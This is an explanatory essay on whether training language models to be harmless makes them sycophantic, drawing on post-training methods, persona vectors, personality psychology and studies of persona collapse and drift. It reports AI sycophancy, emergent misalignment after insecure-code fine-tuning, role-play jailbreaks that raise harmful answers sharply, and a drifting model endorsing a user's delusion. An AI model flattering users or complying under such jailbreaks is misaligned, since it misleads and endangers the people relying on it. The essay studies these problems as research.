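# Does training a language model out of antisocial behaviour make it a flatterer?

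## How an assistant gets its character, and the hypothesis to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the start of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and by choosing one token after another it can write an essay, a program or one side of a conversation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further so that the continuation reads as the reply of a helpful and harmless character. A harmless character does not help with, encourage or carry out harm to users or other people.

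People often complain that such assistants are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with, praise or validate a user more than the facts or the merits support. A sycophantic assistant might call a hopeless business plan brilliant, or drop a correct answer as soon as the user doubts it. One hypothesis is that training assistants to be harmless causes this. According to this hypothesis, antisocial characters in the human writing that models learn from tend to be blunt (they say unwelcome things without softening them), while prosocial characters tend to be accommodating. Developers who suppress the antisocial characters would then suppress the bluntness too, leaving an assistant that agrees too readily.

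### What each stage of training learns from

Most developers do not publish their training recipes. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and intermediate models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order.

Pretraining comes first. The Olmo 3 base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly crawled text, with a large new collection of academic papers. At every position the model predicts the next token, and an optimiser adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the documents as admirable or otherwise, so the model learns to predict forum insults and letters of condolence in the same way.

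The product is a base model, which completes documents and does not yet answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, gave only Bush's name and years in office.

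Olmo 3 had a stage between these two, called "midtraining", which used another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. A modern base model may therefore have already seen a good deal of assistant-like text, which matters for any experiment that assumes it was trained only on human writing.

Everything after this is post-training, which is comparatively short. It took about 9 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, against about 47 for the earlier stages. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now only on requests followed by good answers, so it learns the form of an answer by imitation. Lambert reports that OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe needed roughly 10,000 examples. Tülu 3 used about a million,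 and other models had written most of them, so an assistant can pick up its manners from earlier assistants as well as from people.

Preference training works on whole replies. People, or models in their place, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both methods also give the language model negative examples, which imitation alone does not provide.

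Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style, and illustrates it with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one acknowledges that the situation is stressful, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. The practical advice is nearly the same. If raters choose the warm reply, the comparison records their choice but not whether they wanted kindness, more detail or simply no criticism. The hypothesis about flattery depends on this ambiguity.

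The last common stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a program, a checker tests whether the result is right, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Tone doesn't affect the checker's result, but the Olmo 3 team extended the stage to general chat, where no mechanical test exists. Lambert estimates that post-training used about 5% of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, a model that made the method famous, and reinforcement learning has since taken a rising share. Leading companies now run many rounds of these methods, and some train separate specialist models and merge their skills at the end.

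### The persona selection model

A persona is a character that a language model can write as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it as whatever stays constant across one speaker's documents in the model's training text, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict what that person will write. Knowing the speaker makes the next word easier to predict, so training a network on prediction encourages it to model speakers.

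*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, builds an account of assistants on this idea. According to the paper, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many real people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then selects and refines one of these, the Assistant persona, which users meet by default. The paper compares the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Even a base model can play the Assistant crudely if the prompt looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant, because the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say next.

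The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats training as evidence. After pretraining, the network holds many hypotheses about who the Assistant is, some of them helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example pairs a prompt x with a reply y, and a character c gains or loses weight according to how well it would have predicted that reply. In the notation of probability:

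P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

The left side is the character's weight after the example. The right side contains the chance that this character would give this reply and the character's weight before the example.

Training a model to be gentle could also teach it to flatter. Suppose developers reward a gentle refusal to write a cruel message. A patient nurse would reply that way, and so would a nervous clerk who never contradicts anyone. The reward makes the model more likely to act like either of them, and less likely to act like a sarcastic comedian. Rewarding more refusals like this would not favour the nurse over the clerk; only examples in which the right reply contradicts the user can do that.

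The same reasoning offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave violent advice in conversations unrelated to code after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. A person who slips holes into a stranger's program unasked is more likely to be malicious than careful, so on the persona account, the fine-tuning makes the model more likely to act like a malicious character in other ways too.

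Marks and colleagues are uncertain how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they doubt that it explains everything. At one extreme, which they illustrate with a masked monster, the network has aims of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network resembles an operating system and is neutral about the persona it runs. Between these they place a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses among personas. In their example, if developers reward engagement, a router could keep switching personas until one holds the user's attention, even though no single persona wants attention. A better persona would not cure sycophancy that arose this way, because the sycophancy would not be a trait of any persona.

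They are also unsure whether the account will continue to hold, because longer post-training gives a network more room to learn behaviour that no character in its pretraining text showed. They had not noticed the account losing predictive power during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they find it plausible that it will. *Story Imprinting* (2026) also complicates the account. Its experiments suggest that an assistant can pick up arbitrary quirks from stories about human beings, even though those stories are not direct evidence about who the Assistant is.

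A reader commenting on *the persona selection model* objected more generally that the account fits results too easily after the fact. If training on insecure code had left the model otherwise decent, proponents could have explained that too, by saying that most insecure code comes from well-meaning novices. A co-author replied that this explanation was never equally good, because the training examples look malicious rather than careless. The reader still thought that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more. The idea that models flatter because they have learned to play nice characters also needs to be tested by predictions made in advance.

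Accounts also differ on what post-training selects. One view is that it selects a whole character, such as the nurse or the clerk, whose traits come as a bundle. Minder and colleagues instead describe the ordinary assistant as a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. If they are right, training might take the assistant's kindness from one source and its candour (telling users unwelcome truths when they matter, in whatever tone) from another.

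### Finding a trait inside the network

Researchers can look for personas in a model's writing or in its internal activity. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer the token's state is a long list of numbers called its activation. Each layer adds its result to the list it received, and this running total is called the "residual stream". An activation is also a point in a space with many dimensions, and a trait may correspond to a direction in that space.

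A persona vector is such a direction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that the field has no precise definition of "persona" and uses the word interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". Most persona vectors track a single trait, such as sycophancy or rudeness, rather than a complete character.

The usual way to extract one, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, starts from a description of the trait in plain words. A capable model turns the description into pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. The model under study then answers a set of questions under both. In the version of Moskvoretskii and colleagues there are 20 questions and five phrasings of the instruction. Another model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the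 researchers discard the failures. For each answer that remains, they average the activations at one chosen layer over all its tokens. The persona vector v is the mean for the answers that show the trait minus the mean for the answers that do not:

v = mean activation (trait shown) − mean activation (trait not shown)

Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers give them a third-person description of a character and ask what that character would do.

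Steering means adding the vector to the model's activity while it writes. At the chosen layer, for every new token, the activation h changes as follows:

h ← h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it, without changing the network's weights. Activations differ in size from one model to another, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues rescale v to the typical activation size in the model they steer, which makes a given strength comparable across models. Researchers can also use the vector to predict the trait. The further an activation lies along v, the more of the trait they should expect in the reply, and Lambert notes that they can measure this before the first word appears. A similar subtraction, between a model's default replies and its replies in many other roles, gives the Assistant Axis, which measures how close a model stays to its default character.

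Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of answers, and this is a weakness when studying which traits occur together. If the sycophantic answers also happen to be warmer and longer, the "sycophancy" vector will contain some warmth and some length, and steering with it will change all three.

### The hypothesis in four premises

The history of preference training gives the hypothesis some plausibility. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic optimised for helpfulness and harmlessness in an influential 2022 paper, but did not focus explicitly on honesty because they expected other techniques to serve it better. But the fact that assistants flatter does not confirm the hypothesis, since raters who like to hear that they are right would reward flattery directly, and a cast of characters would not be needed to explain it. The claim that training for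 harmlessness leads to flattery depends on four separate premises, each of which could be false.

1. Post-training narrows the range of personas that a model writes as. This would be wrong if post-trained models showed as wide a spread of manners and values as their base models. A weaker result is possible too: if a one-line instruction brings the blunt characters back in full, post-training has moved the default and left the range alone.

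2. Among the available personas, the prosocial ones are also the more accommodating. Fiction and life both contain stern nurses and charming swindlers. If such cases are common enough that, across a large sample of personas, concern for others does not go with a readiness to give way, then suppressing cruelty need not remove bluntness.

3. Accommodating personas are more sycophantic. A courteous, cooperative character can still say that a sum is wrong. The test is to have a model write as many characters, from the most agreeable to the least, and count how often each endorses a false claim or praises poor work. Equal rates would break the link between an accommodating manner and flattery.

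4. Training cannot separate these traits at a reasonable cost. One method that made a model markedly less sycophantic while it stayed as harmless and as capable as before would show that the trade-off is not one of principle. The trade-off could survive in practice, if the method demanded data or computing that developers will not pay for, or if it worked only on small models. It could also turn out to belong to particular ways of training, such as rewarding gentle refusals without ever rewarding a justified "no, that is wrong".

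## Agreeable, polite, warm, sycophantic, harmless: what the words mean

The four premises depend on words whose everyday meanings overlap. A "nice" person might care about others, have good manners, or never argue. People who have one of these qualities often have the others, which makes it easy to blame one for the effects of another.

### One business plan, four replies

Suppose a user wants to put $50,000, all of their savings, into a café. They expect to sell 30 cups of coffee a day at $4 each, which comes to about $3,600 a month. The rent is $4,000 a month, so the café would lose money before the user had paid for milk or staff. They plan to resign from their job on Friday, and they ask an assistant whether the plan is good. Here are four possible replies:

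- Kind and candid: "I can see how much you want this, and I'd hate for you to lose your savings on it. At 30 cups a day you'd take about $3,600 a month, and the rent is $4,000. Please don't resign until we've found a version that adds up."
- Kind and flattering: "I love this! Your passion comes through on every page, and your customers will feel it too. You've thought of everything. Go for it!"
- Harsh and candid: "This is a stupid plan. Your sales don't cover the rent, which you'd know if you had bothered to add them up. Keep your job."
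- Harsh and false: "Nobody in your town buys coffee, and nobody would buy it from you. Give up."

The kind and flattering reply is the most pleasant to read but the most harmful, because it encourages the user to lose their savings. The harsh and false reply is also harmful, because it insults the user and gives a bad reason for stopping. A user who knows that the other cafés in town are full may ignore it and sign the lease. The harsh and candid reply does a small harm by insulting the user, but it also tells them the fact they most need. Without the insult, it would merely be blunt: "Your sales don't cover the rent. Keep your job." The kind and candid reply will disappoint the user but does them no harm.

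Both replies that mention the rent are candid, because candour depends on content. A warm reply has a friendly and concerned manner. Sycophancy depends on the facts as well as the words, so "Go for it!" would not be sycophantic if the café were likely to make money.

Flattery can itself be harmful, so training for harmlessness could push a model either towards flattery or away from it. Raters who look only for hostility will prefer the flattering reply to the harsh and candid one, while those who think about the user's savings will prefer the candid one. The stakes are often lower, and overpraising a birthday poem rarely hurts anyone. But some harm may build up slowly, such as the effect that *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports in its title.

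That paper also lists the different things researchers have counted as sycophancy: agreeing with false factual claims, supporting the user's political views or their side in a personal quarrel, and failing to question how the user has framed a request for advice. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In the paper's experiments, the team compared an AI instructed to affirm people's views with one instructed to stay impartial, and in two studies added a third instructed to challenge them. All had the same instructions about tone, so that the comparison would measure the effect of agreement rather than friendliness.

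*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) objects that existing classifications overlook emotional agreement. An assistant could, for example, share the user's excitement about the café without making any claim about its finances. People may like this, since in the four studies behind *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), excitement in a reply was associated with favourable perceptions of the AI, while obsequiousness was not. The paper also found a link between sycophancy and perceived empathy, and warns that making an AI more empathetic will not help if the same qualities make it seem both understanding and sycophantic. These findings give the hypothesis some support, but they concern how replies come across to raters, and the kind and candid reply about the café would probably seem empathetic too.

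### Where psychologists put flattery

Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, called the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Agreeableness covers trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. Questionnaires divide it into narrower traits called facets. *Facet scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness* lists six: trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness.

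A flatterer can score low on one of these facets, straightforwardness, and high on another, compliance. A handout from the Psychiatry & Psychotherapy Podcast's *The Big Five* (2020) describes people high in straightforwardness as frank and direct, and people low in it as able to use flattery to get what they want. Someone who flattered the café owner for gain would therefore score as less agreeable on straightforwardness, while someone who backed down whenever the owner objected would score as more agreeable on compliance. A single agreeableness score isn't enough to distinguish a candid person who sometimes yields from an insincere person who never does.

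Compliance also seems to have the weakest link to antisocial character of the six facets. *Relations of five-factor model antagonism facets with personality disorder symptomatology* compared the facets with antisocial, narcissistic, paranoid and other personality disorder traits. In scores based on interviews, every facet except compliance showed the expected relation. The results from self-report questionnaires were less clear.

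Agreeableness can also be divided into only two parts, compassion and politeness. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, define compassion as emotional concern for others, and politeness as a tendency to respect others, follow social norms and hold back aggressive impulses. A typical questionnaire item for compassion, quoted in *The psychology of professional and student actors*, is "I like to do things for others", and one for politeness is "I hate to seem pushy". A compassionate person might tell the café owner about the rent, while a polite one might feel it is not their place.

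But politeness in this sense involves more than good manners. Zhao and colleagues had 560 people divide money in several games. In some games, whatever players gave away came out of their own share, while in others their share was fixed and they chose only how much a partner would get. Politeness predicted kinder choices across all the games, and compassion did not. At least in these games, the people who followed social norms and restrained their aggression also treated others better.

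The HEXACO model of personality has six factors, one more than the Big Five, and separates honesty from agreeableness. The extra factor is Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. Lee and Ashton write in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory* that people low in sincerity will flatter others or pretend to like them to get favours. HEXACO agreeableness is narrower than the Big Five version and covers forgivingness, gentleness, flexibility and patience. People low in gentleness tend to be critical of others. People low in flexibility are stubborn and willing to argue, while those high in it avoid arguments and go along with suggestions even when these may be unreasonable.

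So the café owner could hear "Go for it!" from an insincere person who wants something or from a flexible one who dislikes arguments. Bluntness mostly reflects low gentleness and low flexibility. If antisocial people are low in Honesty-Humility but about average in HEXACO agreeableness, they need not be especially blunt, and training could suppress antisocial characters without losing many blunt ones.

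Lee and Ashton tested something close to this on the "Dark Triad", a name for three traits that psychologists use to study selfish and harmful people. Psychopathy is callous and remorseless exploitation of others. Machiavellianism combines manipulation with insincerity. Narcissism involves dominance, a need for attention and a sense of entitlement. Lee and Ashton (2005), in *Psychopathy, Machiavellianism, and Narcissism in the Five-Factor Model and the HEXACO model*, gave questionnaires to 164 undergraduates and found these correlations:

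| | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-Humility (HEXACO) | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.53 |
| Sincerity, a facet of Honesty-Humility | −0.57 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | −0.39 | −0.44 | −0.04 |

If these relations are linear, someone one standard deviation lower in psychopathy should on average be 0.72 standard deviations higher in Honesty-Humility, but only 0.15 higher in HEXACO agreeableness. If the characters in a language model followed the same pattern, suppressing the psychopathic ones would leave characters who are much more honest and only slightly more yielding. Suppressing them would also remove some flatterers, because the students who scored high on psychopathy and Machiavellianism scored low on sincerity.

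The prediction is weaker with the Big Five, where the corresponding figure is 0.39. Psychologists disagree about which model describes antisocial people better. Delroy Paulhus, who helped name the Dark Triad, favours HEXACO here. Paulhus and Klaiber (2020) call attempts to map the dark traits onto the Big Five messy, and report that Honesty-Humility subsumes the dark traits. Affective empathy (sharing other people's emotions) also matters. A meta-analysis, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, puts its correlation with psychopathy at about −0.35.

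Denissen, Soto and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating prosocial vs. antisocial trait content in Big Five measurement*, tried to add an honesty scale to a standard Big Five questionnaire, with items such as "Is cunning, tricks people". The new scale agreed well with existing measures of honesty and of the dark traits. But over three studies they could not show that it was distinct enough from agreeableness, and they concluded that honesty is best measured as a facet of agreeableness.

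That result makes the traits harder to separate, but it gives the hypothesis little support. If honesty is part of agreeableness, more agreeable people should tend to be less deceptive, whereas the hypothesis requires kinder characters to be worse at telling the truth. However, sincerity in these questionnaires mostly means not manipulating people. A sincere person might still say nothing about the rent, and none of these scales measures candour directly.

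The characters in a language model also come from text, and writers may make their villains blunter than real psychopaths are. The human results therefore give a reason to expect the traits to separate in a model, but experiments on models are needed to check this. Antisocial traits can also separate from each other. In *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026), Berg and Lulla found that strengthening Dark Triad features in one model made it more exploitative and callous but no more deceptive.

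### When agreeable people do harm

In his well-known obedience experiments, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which the volunteers did not know were fake. In *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm*, Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues (2015) studied people who had taken part in a version staged as a French television game show, to see whether personality predicted who obeyed.

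Each participant questioned a contestant, who was really an accomplice, and gave a shock for every wrong answer. The shocks rose in steps of 20 volts up to 460. From 80 volts the participant heard recorded grunts, later screams and pleas to stop, and then silence. If the participant hesitated, the host pressed them to go on, up to five times. In the standard version, 81% obeyed.

About eight months later the researchers telephoned participants under the pretext of an opinion poll, and 66 of them rated themselves on a list of 40 adjectives. People who were more agreeable tended to have given stronger shocks, with a correlation of 0.26. The correlation was 0.34 for conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and dutiful. The other three Big Five traits were not significantly related to shock strength.

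This is a modest result from a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for agreeableness runs from 0.03 to 0.47, so the true correlation could be close to zero. The agreeableness scale was short and only moderately reliable. Participants described themselves after the experiment, so having obeyed or refused might have changed how they saw themselves. Bègue and colleagues think this is unlikely because such traits are fairly stable. They also cite an earlier experiment with an unethical request, in which no standard personality measure distinguished those who obeyed from those who refused.

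Still, the result has a plausible explanation. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews explanations of Milgram's findings, including one that obedient participants mostly feared a confrontation. Milgram himself noted that they dreaded seeming arrogant or rude. On average, about 11% of participants completed the shocks in versions where they could stop without clashing directly with the experimenter, compared with about 55% in versions where they could not.

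The pattern seems different when people choose freely. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants decided for themselves how many shocks to order, and those higher in psychopathy ordered more, with a correlation of 0.37. Together, these experiments suggest that callous people do more harm when the choice is theirs, while agreeable people may do more when someone present wants them to. An assistant is often in the second situation, as when the café owner plainly hopes to hear "yes" and going along is both polite and harmful. The comparison is imperfect, because in Milgram's design the person giving the orders was not the one who suffered.

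### Three routes to the same flattery

If fear of confrontation can produce obedience, it might produce sycophancy too. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, July 2026) proposes three modes of sycophancy, each built from HEXACO facets. All three include high flexibility.

The first is warmth-driven accommodation, which adds gentleness and a need for emotional support. An assistant might tell the café owner, "I know what this means to you, and I'm right behind you." The second is socially motivated agreement, or ingratiation, which adds liveliness and low sincerity, as in "Brilliant. You have a real head for business." The third is conflict avoidance, which adds anxiety, as in "You know your town better than I do, so I'm sure it will be fine."

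The hypothesis that training out antisocial behaviour produces flattery best fits warmth-driven accommodation, in which a character gives way out of kindness. Ingratiation should become rarer as developers suppress antisocial characters, because low sincerity goes with psychopathy and Machiavellianism. A model could learn to avoid conflict without being kind or malicious, just from training that penalized replies that upset people.

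Jain and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, 948 situations with social pressure to agree. In each situation, they told the model to play a character in one of the three modes, and again to play a "neutral baseline" character. The sycophantic replies looked much alike. A judge model, given only the text, had to choose between the three modes, the baseline and a deliberately unsycophantic character. It chose correctly 57.8% of the time, but recognised only 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant replies. Yet a simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated the modes perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

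Perfect separation is less impressive than it sounds, because different instructions would probably leave different traces in the activity. The team therefore also removed the characters, so that only the situations supplied the pressure. A classifier still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy, though the team acknowledges that it may have picked up regularities in the situations' wording.

In 84.7% of situations, the baseline model's internal activity was closer to the conflict-avoidant mode than to the other two, but its text was most often closest to ingratiation (54.2%). Jain and colleagues suggest that post-training may leave a model's internal activity conflict-avoidant while its replies look like attempts to please.

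If this were right, making the model less warm would be the wrong remedy. But the evidence is thin. The baseline's instructions described a thoughtful and balanced person who responds honestly and keeps their own view when they believe it is correct, so the baseline was not the model's ordinary Assistant persona. The baseline's activity also formed its own cluster, and conflict avoidance was only the closest to it of three types of sycophancy. The team also studied only one model and did not compare it with its base model, so they could not tell what post-training had changed.

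The baseline's replies also don't look especially timid. In one situation, a respected doctor praises a patient who has private worries about her treatment. All three sycophantic characters accept the praise and drop the worries. The baseline character thanks the doctor warmly, then says she has some questions about the treatment plan. On a sycophancy index from 0 to 1, the baseline averaged about 0.35, and the sycophantic characters averaged 0.79 or more. The unsycophantic character, whose instructions put accuracy ahead of social comfort, averaged about 0.05.

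### Correlations and trade-offs

Suppose it turned out that more harmless models really are less candid on average. That would be a correlation, and it would not yet show that developers must give up one quality to get the other. A trade-off exists at a given model only if no reachable model is better on one quality and at least as good on the other. In symbols, let H(m) be the harmlessness of a model m and C(m) its candour. There is a trade-off at m if no reachable model m′ satisfies

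H(m′) ≥ H(m) and C(m′) ≥ C(m), with at least one of the two strictly greater.

If three models score 60, 70 and 80 for harmlessness and 80, 70 and 60 for candour, the correlation between the two qualities is −1. If a fourth model then scores 80 on both, the correlation is still negative, at about −0.45, but nobody has to choose between harmlessness and candour, because the fourth model matches or beats each of the others on both.

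Two qualities can also be positively correlated across models and still conflict among the best ones. Suppose four models have harmlessness scores of 50, 60, 80 and 90, and candour scores of 50, 60, 90 and 80. The correlation is 0.9, perhaps because the better models had more training of every kind. But if these are the only reachable models, a developer who already has one of the best two can raise one score only by lowering the other. Correlations among people likewise show only which combinations are common, while a developer wants to know which are possible.

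A kind and candid reply to the café owner is easy to write by hand, so the two qualities are compatible. It is harder to train a model to produce such replies reliably, including for users who would much rather hear "Go for it!" That combination may be reachable for a well-funded developer but not for a small one, which would then face a trade-off.

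## Does post-training narrow the range of personas?

The first premise can mean three things, and researchers have used the word "collapse" for more than one of them. Suppose the café owner asks a model the same question in sixteen fresh conversations. If nearly all the replies sound like the same person, the model's default range of personas has narrowed. If the owner asks for a ruthless investor's verdict and gets a mild one, other characters have become harder to evoke. If nothing in the network's activity corresponds to a ruthless investor any more, so that no prompt or vector could bring one back, the character has vanished.

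A narrow default range of personas would be enough to make an assistant flatter people in everyday use, but an instruction might correct this. If post-training had removed the blunt personas, developers would have to teach bluntness from scratch. There is strong evidence that post-training narrows the default, and mixed evidence on whether it makes other personas harder to evoke. Most of the evidence suggests that it doesn't remove them.

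### Sixteen answers from one model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how far the default narrows at each stage of post-training. They had 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 each write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, stories and contested moral questions. A separate network turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They scored semantic diversity as the average distance between the lists for pairs of answers.

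The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning straight from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
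| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The training data seem to matter as much as the method. Think was trained on answers from only two teacher models and lost most of its diversity at once. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, was trained on answers from a wider set of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost.

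The narrowing affects meaning more than wording. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model chose Think's stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

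The loss of diversity was among the largest on questions where people's values differ. Think lost 78% of its diversity on one such set, although a classifier found that its answers still tended to contradict one another. Instruct's answers mostly stopped contradicting one another, so it seems to have settled on a stance as well as a style. These scores don't identify the stance, because sixteen copies of the kind and candid reply about the café would look just as uniform as sixteen copies of "Go for it!"

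Optimising for reward can narrow a model even when nobody prefers one good answer to another. This training maximises expected reward, the sum over all replies y of p(y)·r(y), where p(y) is the chance of the reply and r(y) its reward. If two replies earn the same reward, the sum is the same whether the model gives both equally often or always gives one. The more likely reply also comes up more often in training, so it is reinforced more and can become even more likely. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this explains why narrowing persists even under careful tuning. But the effect can be small, as in the RL-Zero models, which kept 93% of their diversity.

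Post-training also makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants to measure how much probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both effects are small, but in Alibaba's Qwen family the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

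Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top guess matched people's choices less often than before post-training. This would not happen if the models had only become more certain and so missed the noise in human behaviour. The gap was widest in reasoning tasks and in experiments on language. People make predictable mistakes in reasoning, so a model that has learned to avoid them will predict people less well, even if it is no more polite. Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on earlier data of the same kind, predicted people better than before, even in experiments it had not seen.

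### Where the Assistant sits among 275 roles

These studies show that the default is narrower, but not which character it has narrowed to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester, an oracle and a hive, and asked each role 240 questions, with the instruction worded five ways. One question was what the character thought of people who take credit for others' work. An acerbic character should answer that differently from a diplomatic one. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers that stayed in character to get a vector.

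They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from characters such as bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary Assistant persona sat almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It was less extreme on the other leading components, at 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant Axis, the difference between the default persona and the average of the other roles, lies close to the first component.

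The default persona stands out for sober professionalism rather than the gentleness one would expect from the hypothesis. Some of the roles nearest to it, such as the reviewer and the examiner, involve finding fault. In Qwen, the third component seemed to run from empathetic roles (caregiver, counsellor, healer) to blunt ones (hacker, spy, saboteur), though the team put a question mark after that label. The Assistant was somewhere in the middle.

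Other results from the same study fit the hypothesis better. In Llama, the traits closest to the default included patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive, and the furthest included edgy, petty and sarcastic. The team also steered two base models towards the Assistant end and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". With steering, the completions more often described the speaker as friendly, kind or helpful. So the characters from which post-training builds an assistant appear to be agreeable, although an assistant could describe itself as friendly and still tell the café owner about the rent.

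The space of characters seems to come from pretraining. When the team ran the Gemma role-play answers through Gemma's base model, they found almost the same components. Post-training had moved the default character to one edge of that space but left the space mostly unchanged.

### A loose tether

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers a model to its Assistant persona. Part of their evidence comes from jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play a character, such as an eco-extremist, who would comply with a harmful request. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the requests without such a character, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. A single instruction is therefore usually enough to bring an antisocial character back in these models. They date from 2024 and 2025, and newer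 assistants may be harder to move from their default persona.

A model can also leave its default persona without anyone asking it to, which the team calls "persona drift". They simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and tracked the models' position along the Assistant Axis. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the model's own nature moved them away from it. The user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, so drift is mostly a response to that message. Characters far from the Assistant were often harmless, but models were more likely to answer a harmful request after moving away.

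To prevent drift, the team used "activation capping", which acts only when the activity falls below a chosen level on the axis. With h for the activation, v for the Assistant Axis and τ for the chosen level, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the axis. The rule raises it to τ if it is below τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Capping several layers this way cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

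In one of the simulated conversations, a user became more and more convinced that they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the model uncritically supported the delusion as it drifted away from the Assistant persona, while the capped model, which was held to that persona, replied with suitable hedging. If the Assistant persona were the source of flattery, holding the model to it should have increased the flattery. This is one conversation with one model, but it shows that a character far from the default can be a flatterer too.

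### Asking for other characters

A jailbreak can succeed even if the model plays the villain badly, so it says little about how well a model can still play other people. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how strongly a described persona moves a model's answers, before and after post-training. They gave seven pairs of open models a short description of a person, a situation, and a choice between answers A and B. Then they changed one attribute of the person, such as a high or low tolerance for risk, and recorded the change in the log odds of choosing A:

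effect = log odds of A (one value of the attribute) − log odds of A (another value)

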